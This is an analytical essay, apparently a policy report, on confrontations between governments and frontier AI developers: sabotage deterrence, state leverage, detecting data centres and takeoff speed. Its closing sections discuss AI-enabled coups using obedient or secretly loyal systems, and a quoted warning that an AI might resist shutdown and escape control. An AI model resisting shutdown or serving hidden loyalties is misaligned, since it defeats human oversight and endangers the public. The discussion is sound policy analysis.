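*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises the more damaging objection that MAIM lacks a line anyone could police. AI systems take over research gradually, so there may be no particular day on which a rival fully automates it. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will make states accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI is not against using force, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 that countries under a treaty should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre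 by airstrike.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work with vague lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice if the power grid failed, while an automated research programme might look from outside like any other busy data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja also dispute MIRI's fear that a recursion might be over in days or weeks, and say most projections put it at months or years. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Inspectors could check that more easily, though it would also restrict a great deal of harmless AI.

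### Delay, denial and escalation

Sabotage may only slow a project down. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. In war games about superintelligence, American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. A few games are weak evidence, but they suggest that a determined government might continue despite the delay.

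Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) observe in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a critique from RAND, that a state loses its AI project whether it stops the project itself or a rival destroys it, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. The state may as well try to finish the project. To deter it, the rival would have to threaten something worse, such as an attack on targets unrelated to AI, and that would make a wider war more likely.

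Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would be more effective than this. The largest data centres are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A government that raced anyway would have to spend heavily on protection. They admit that the idea could be useful without preventing superintelligence, since it could still slow the race and push states towards inspections. Their position is sensible, but a delay is much less than the "malfunction" in the idea's name.

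Hendrycks and Khoja also say that critics' complaints are really about the race, since governments would misread each other and consider preventive strikes whether or not anyone had written about MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) partly agrees, finding that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation. But it adds that the threat works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. A president who thought of AI as ordinary software would see an attack on a data centre as an unprovoked act of war. Belief in MAIM is far from universal. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats it as an example of the hype about AI's effect on deterrence.

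Two of the RAND critics have since worked on alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry more resilient, so that a rival has less to gain from starting a conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, warn that hardening AI projects too much could itself look like preparation for a bid for dominance, so an American developer deciding how heavily to fortify a data centre would get conflicting advice.

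### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that racing at all is a mistake. A country trying to win would have to avoid provoking an attack by a nuclear-armed rival, then keep control of a system it had built in a hurry and in secret, and finally stop the small group in charge of that system from overruling Congress and the courts. They call this the Manhattan Trap, because the belief that makes racing attractive, that superintelligence gives its owner decisive military power, also makes each of these dangers worse.

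People who favour racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman describe a trust dilemma, in which both countries like mutual restraint best and each races only if it expects the other to. Moderately good inspections might then be enough, because neither side wants to cheat and each needs only some reassurance about the other. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be fairly easy to detect from its computers and electricity use, but Arnold disagrees.

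Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on what leaders believe. A president who was confident that American engineers could control superintelligence, and that China would not dare to attack, would prefer winning to restraint and would again face a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman have shown that such confidence would be reckless if superintelligence is as powerful as its promoters say, but they have not shown that leaders will lack it.

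### What protection costs a developer

A private company can hire guards and good security engineers, but it can't shoot down missiles and would struggle to keep out a foreign intelligence service for long. If rival states came to see its data centres as targets, it would need its own government to catch spies, defend the buildings and threaten retaliation. In return, that government would probably want vetted staff, a say over where the company builds, and detailed knowledge of what it is training. China's travel list is an early and rather harsh version of this arrangement, which the researchers had no chance to negotiate.

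The government would also need enough control to keep its promises to other governments. If Washington told Beijing that no American company would hand its research over entirely to AI systems, it would have to be able to stop OpenAI or Anthropic from doing so. The fear of sabotage therefore gives a state a reason to control even a loyal and obedient company, to which the argument from the monopoly on force would not apply.

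Something similar happened to a drug company in August 1998, when the United States destroyed the privately owned al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies. Officials said a soil sample showed the factory was involved in making nerve gas. The evidence was weak, and the factory had been making ordinary medicines. Its owner, Salah Idris, denied any link to chemical weapons or terrorism. The company sued for compensation, and in 2010 an American appeals court dismissed the case because judges could not review the president's decision to strike.

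## Who would prevail in a confrontation

Here are the answers to the five questions for each case, much shortened.

| Case | What the state controlled | Which body | Procedure | Cost to the private party | Who had leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic engineering, 1974–86 | Some experiments, later products and outdoor releases | NIH, Cambridge, then FDA, EPA and USDA | Published rules, hearings, appeals | Delay, safety equipment, clinical trials | Both sides, fairly evenly |
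| Dangerous pathogens | Listed organisms, the staff who handle them, research grants | CDC and USDA with the FBI; research funders | Mostly published rules, with appeals | Vetting, inspections, sometimes a halt to work | The state over any one laboratory |
| WuXi AppTec, 2026 | Pentagon purchases | Pentagon | Listing first, court afterwards | Lost customers | Mixed, since American drug firms need WuXi |
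| Nuclear energy after 1946 | Fissile material, plants, patents, information | Atomic Energy Commission | Secret decisions; licences and hearings for power stations from 1954 | No private industry before 1954 | The state, though DuPont could leave |
| Encryption, 1976–2000 | Exports and some inventions | State and Commerce departments, Patent Office | Case-by-case decisions, often without reasons | Lost foreign sales, threat of prosecution | The software industry, in the end |
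| Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 | Government purchases and, briefly, Anthropic's other customers | President and Department of War | Announcement on social media, written reasons later | Lost contracts, worried customers | Both; neither gave in |
| Order of June 2026 | Access to two models | Commerce Department | Private letter with immediate effect | About 18 days without its best products | Mostly the state |
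| Accord of September 2026 | Nothing by compulsion | White House | Voluntary signature | Cost of audits | Mostly the companies |
| China's AI developers | Public chatbots, sales to foreigners, some people's travel | Internet regulator, planning commission, border authorities | Published test for chatbots, otherwise unexplained orders | A $2 billion sale undone, staff who can't travel | The state |

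None of the private parties in these cases could have coerced the government. The most DuPont could do was leave Hanford, and the most Netscape could do was complain to Congress. The cases are therefore fairly good evidence of how a state treats a company that has something dangerous or useful, but weak evidence of how it would treat a rival that could coerce it.

The choice of agency mattered less than the procedure it followed. A civilian commission ran the nuclear monopoly, and a department that mostly deals with trade shut down Fable 5. Drug makers could plan around a published standard, but WuXi AppTec and Anthropic lost business before any judge had looked at the government's reasons.

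### What predicts security treatment

Officials mostly used security powers when a technology could hurt many people who had never chosen to use it, or when they or a rival government wanted it for war or spying. Insulin from engineered bacteria met neither condition. Anthrax could kill bystanders, but the United States had given up biological weapons, so it vetted the owners of anthrax and let them keep it. Encryption hurt nobody directly but hindered American spying, so the government controlled exports and left domestic use alone. Plutonium met both conditions, because it could destroy a city and the armed forces wanted more of it, and Congress made all of it government property.

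Frontier AI has both features, though so far in a weaker form. If the pattern holds, its developers should expect stricter treatment than owners of anthrax. But nine cases can't prove much, and a different selection might show a different pattern.

A scare usually determined when governments acted. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act within a year of Hiroshima and the Bioterrorism Act about eight months after the anthrax letters. The June order came one day after Amazon's report. Dean Ball's point about regulators probably matters too, because a government with no agency for a technology has no milder option when a scare comes.

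Whether the controls worked depended on having something scarce to control, such as bomb material or the chips that run closed AI models. Anyone could copy the encryption program PGP, and anyone can copy open models.

### Law, and what a government can afford to do

Most of a government's powers over a company are powers to stop it from doing things. The government can forbid sales, cancel contracts, delay a grid connection, put its own chip orders ahead of the company's, or arrest the chief executive. It also decides which foreigners may work in the country. In September 2025, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use to join American technology firms. The fee took effect two days later.

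Herd (2025), in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, argues that existing American law is probably enough for the government to take control of AI that could match people at any mental task. He expects the government to start gently, perhaps by sending a couple of officials to each leading company to say that their bosses would like to follow its progress and to mention what could happen if it refused. Legal orders would come later, as the danger seemed nearer. He thinks a company that tried to evade a determined government would fail unless its AI improved very quickly.

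Seth Herd says he is no expert in law, and two chatbots supplied his list of statutes the government could use, which included export controls and the Defense Production Act. The list held up quite well the following year, when the government used existing export law to take two models off the market in an afternoon. Herd also thought a company would be foolish to fight the government in court, but Anthropic took its dispute with the Pentagon to court and won about half of what it asked for.

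The economist Tyler Cowen is more interested in what the government can afford to do with its powers. While Fable 5 was offline in June, he listed several constraints in Marginal Revolution's *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*:

- The government needs the leading companies to stay in business, and would like their share offerings to go reasonably well. The companies in turn need foreign customers and foreign researchers.
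- It wants to use access to American models as a source of influence abroad, so it can't simply cut everyone off.
- It has to stay ahead of China, and meanwhile open models keep improving.
- It can't enforce a rule that only citizens may use a model, because a foreign agent can hire a disloyal American.
- It could not nationalize these companies and then run them effectively.

Cowen guessed that officials would strengthen some of their own systems and then let the model return, perhaps with more safeguards. The model did return, with a new safeguard. He also expected the confrontation to recur, with both sides weaker each time. That had not yet happened by early December. There had been no second public order, and Anthropic had raised a record sum from investors.

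Most of the constraints Cowen lists limit how long a government can maintain a ban, not whether it can impose one. They also depend on officials giving weight to ordinary concerns, and a government that feared for its own survival would be very unlikely to spare a company to protect its share price.

### What the developer can withhold

A developer's staff are its best protection against a government takeover. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, and it soon did. If officials seized a company, most of the people they needed might resign. The Pentagon still got its drone software, however, because Palantir and other firms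 took over Google's work.

Andrew Curran, who comments on AI news online, replied to Cowen that if AI systems did the research, the government could take the weights and data centres and carry on without the staff who built them. This is a good argument about future models, but not about today's. Even with future models, somebody would have to judge whether the AI's work was sound, and in June officials relied heavily on Amazon to tell them what Fable 5 could do. Automation would also weaken the employees' position against their own managers, because threatening to resign works only if the company needs them.

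A developer's model weights are valuable to a government that wants to use them, but they give the developer very little protection from a government that only wants to stop it. Courts can protect a developer, but they are slow. Customers and the public are less dependable. Hospitals and banks that rely on a model will complain if it disappears, but public support for Senator Sanders's bill to take half of the big AI companies was strong enough to alarm David Sacks.

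The state also grows more dependent on a developer as agencies build its model into their work. A country with only one good developer is in the weakest position. In a June column excerpted on his blog Marginal Revolution (2026), Cowen warns that if the French developer Mistral succeeded, it would have a great deal of leverage over French politics and foreign policy. He adds that foreigners are sometimes less oppressive because they care less about you. The United States has several leading developers, so the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI on the day it banned Anthropic.

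### Finding a data centre and finding a laboratory

A frontier developer's main equipment is very hard to hide. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is designed to draw about 1.2 gigawatts, enough for roughly a million American homes. An ultra-cold freezer that can hold thousands of vials of pathogens uses about as much electricity as one home.

Large AI projects are easier to detect than biological laboratories. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which was fighting xAI over air pollution in Memphis, flew a thermal camera over the company's data centre and found 33 gas turbines running, though xAI had applied for permits for only 15. If an environmental charity can do that, an intelligence agency should be able to as well. The spending is also visible. A passage quoted on Marginal Revolution puts Meta's spending on chips in 2026 at $125 billion, more than Germany's defence budget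 of $114 billion. By contrast, the unlicensed laboratory in Reedley was discovered because an inspector happened to notice a garden hose.

A data centre is also easier to shut down than a store of pathogens. When the power goes off, the model stops running almost at once. Samples in a freezer stay cold for hours, and dried anthrax spores need no power and can survive for decades.

This advantage has limits. Switching off a data centre doesn't erase the model's weights, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. American companies also rent computers abroad, where Washington would need another government's help. A satellite photograph of a building doesn't show what the AI inside can do.

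### Would the government notice in time?

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalize any project on their territory that they thought was close to a takeoff, his word for the rise from roughly human to far superhuman ability. He was less sure that they would notice a takeoff approaching. In 2014 intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard, presumably because few people thought superintelligence was near. He thought they would start looking once respected scientists took the prospect seriously, and that watching the few best-funded projects might be enough to keep track of the leading one.

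Bostrom gave several reasons why governments might still fail to recognise a superintelligence project. Some breakthroughs come without warning, and a secret project could pass for ordinary software development. Officials might be too rigid to understand what they were told, or the subject might become so political that serious people would avoid it. Companies might lobby to keep suspicion away from a profitable business. Bostrom did not rule out a complete intelligence failure. He noted that it took several determined physicists, and a letter signed by Einstein, to interest President Roosevelt in the atomic bomb, and that Roosevelt remained sceptical even when the project was at full scale.

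Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, finds this politically naive because technology firms were already closely tied to the national security system. He has a point, since Anthropic had a Top Secret clearance by 2025 and the NSA reportedly began using Mythos in 2026. But a government can be a company's customer without knowing what the company's next model will do. Bostrom was also wrong about equipment, since he thought AI research needed only a personal computer. Bostrom was more perceptive about officials. For example, Sacks played down Mythos in the spring of 2026.

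How much the government could do would depend on the speed of the takeoff:

- If it took decades, the news would get out, and governments would have time to create new agencies, surveillance and treaties.
- If it took months or years, insiders might keep it secret. But if intelligence agencies were already watching the field, the host state or a powerful foreign one could take over the project or shut it down.
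- If it took minutes, hours or days, nobody outside could react once it had begun. A government could still step in beforehand if it suspected what was coming.

Bostrom thought the slow version was the least likely. He also showed how a modest lead could become decisive. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to a system that does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach superintelligence. A company that starts six months ahead of its rival will have superintelligence in month 12, three months before the rival reaches the point of self-improvement. A state-run project that started six months late would be in the same position as the rival.

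The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought the state would usually win. In the online discussion *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), he wrote that a dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing the world's resources. Even if a company with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times more productive, he added, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces.

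That margin has shrunk. World military spending was about $2.7 trillion in 2024, only a little over 20 times what Meta reportedly plans to spend on chips in 2026. Christiano also made an exception for a sudden jump in AI ability that surprised everyone, the case that worried Bostrom.

### One refusal at three levels of capability

Suppose an American company finishes a new model, the government demands a copy of the weights and a veto over who may use the model, and the company refuses.

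Officials would probably have a rough understanding of today's models, because the leading companies let government testers examine them before release, and investors and customers talk to Washington, as Amazon did. The government could also act first, since a letter from the Commerce Department takes effect within hours and a lawsuit takes weeks. The company could withhold its updates and its engineers' help, but this would do only moderate harm as long as rivals sold similar models and open ones followed within months. Keeping up a ban would be expensive for the government, for the reasons Cowen gives. The government would probably get its veto in practice, but not the weights. This is close to what happened in 2026, when Anthropic gave officials a say over its releases but kept its weights and its two limits on military use.

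If a model could do most AI research by itself, the government might not know, because a company can use such a system internally for months before it sells anything. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of this practice, describes an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to their company's next model. The voluntary tests of 2026 take place before release, so they might miss a model kept internal. Officials have begun to look at the problem. According to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), the Super Intelligence Force has asked the president's science advisers to study model control and accountability. China might learn of such a model before the American government does. *America's Superintelligence Project* concludes that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier laboratory.

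The company would have a head start of perhaps several months, and it would not need violence to exploit it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a company could file patents on an enormous scale or use its temporary influence to shape regulation in its own favour. Once officials found out, the advantage would shift back to the government. The company's staff could no longer stop a government takeover by resigning. The company's progress would depend almost entirely on chips and electricity, which the government can cut off, and it would want protection from foreign sabotage. The government would probably prevail if it learned of the system early and had people who understood it. If it learned six months late, it might be in the position of the slower project in Bostrom's example.

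Finally, suppose the company has a superintelligent system that obeys it. Perhaps only a few people would know. The system could act before officials decided how to respond, and a plan to cut its power would depend on the system not having anticipated it. Noah Smith would say that the company had already won. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the system's abilities would not immediately give the company power, so the police would have some time to act. No evidence can settle this, because nobody has built such a system.

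If the government had a comparable system of its own, however, it would probably win, because its army, territory and power to tax would again matter a great deal. To be sure of winning, a government would have to either build such a system or step in while the research was still being automated. That gives it a reason to intervene early, on poor evidence, and to take over some companies that would never have threatened anyone.

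### Outcomes in which neither side wins

The company and the state might effectively merge. In a *New York Times* column quoted in New Savanna's *Big AI vs. Big Government in the 21st Century* (2026), Ross Douthat sees one path to informal nationalization, and another to a corporate takeover of government or "at least a too-big-to-fail symbiosis". Symbiosis seems the easiest of these to reach. Officials would depend on the company's models, and the company on official protection, until neither could risk letting the other fail.

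Public shareholdings could have a similar effect. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that the US government has recently taken stakes in dozens of companies, including chipmakers and mining firms, and argues that waves of public ownership usually end in disappointment and reversal. A merger with a superintelligence developer might be harder to reverse, because the people who would have to give up control would have the best system for keeping it. It would also leave nobody outside to check the work, a concern that was part of the reason Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission.

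A small group might use AI to seize power from the company and the constitutional government. Until now, anyone planning a coup has needed many people to cooperate. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament in Seoul. Commanders later testified that he had told them to drag the lawmakers out. The soldiers held back, and 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law less than three hours after he declared it.

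Bostrom describes another difficulty for plotters. If 60 people out of 100 can seize power and shut out the rest, then 35 of those 60 can do the same to the other 25, so everyone involved has a reason to respect the existing rules. Obedient AI systems would remove both obstacles, because a leader could replace reluctant soldiers with machines and would need hardly any accomplices.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this danger in a 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups. They worry about AI that obeys only the head of an organisation, a leader with sole access to the most powerful systems, and AI with secret loyalties. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises their argument about secret loyalties, which is that someone could build AI that seems to serve the law and the public but secretly works for a small group, and that a few compromised systems could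 be copied to form a whole workforce.

The plotters could be company executives, generals or a president already in office. A government that won its confrontation with a developer would therefore not have removed the danger, and might have moved it somewhere with fewer outside checks. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want outside experts to examine AI systems for hidden loyalties and several institutions to share access to the strongest systems. Both would be hard to arrange during a dispute over who owns the weights.

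The AI might also end up under nobody's control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an analyst, Predd, who warns that a system pursuing its objectives might have an incentive to resist being turned off. If it could resist, the government would lose its best means of stopping the company, and the company would lose the system they were fighting over. A confrontation could make this more likely, because each side would be in a hurry and the government might shut out the foreign researchers who knew the system best, as it did for two weeks in June. Anyone who used AI to take power would also have to trust it with weapons, and it might then remove them too.

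Herd thinks government control might reduce the risk, because fewer projects would mean fewer chances for a reckless one. But he also expects it to make the race with China more hostile, and he doesn't know which effect would be larger.
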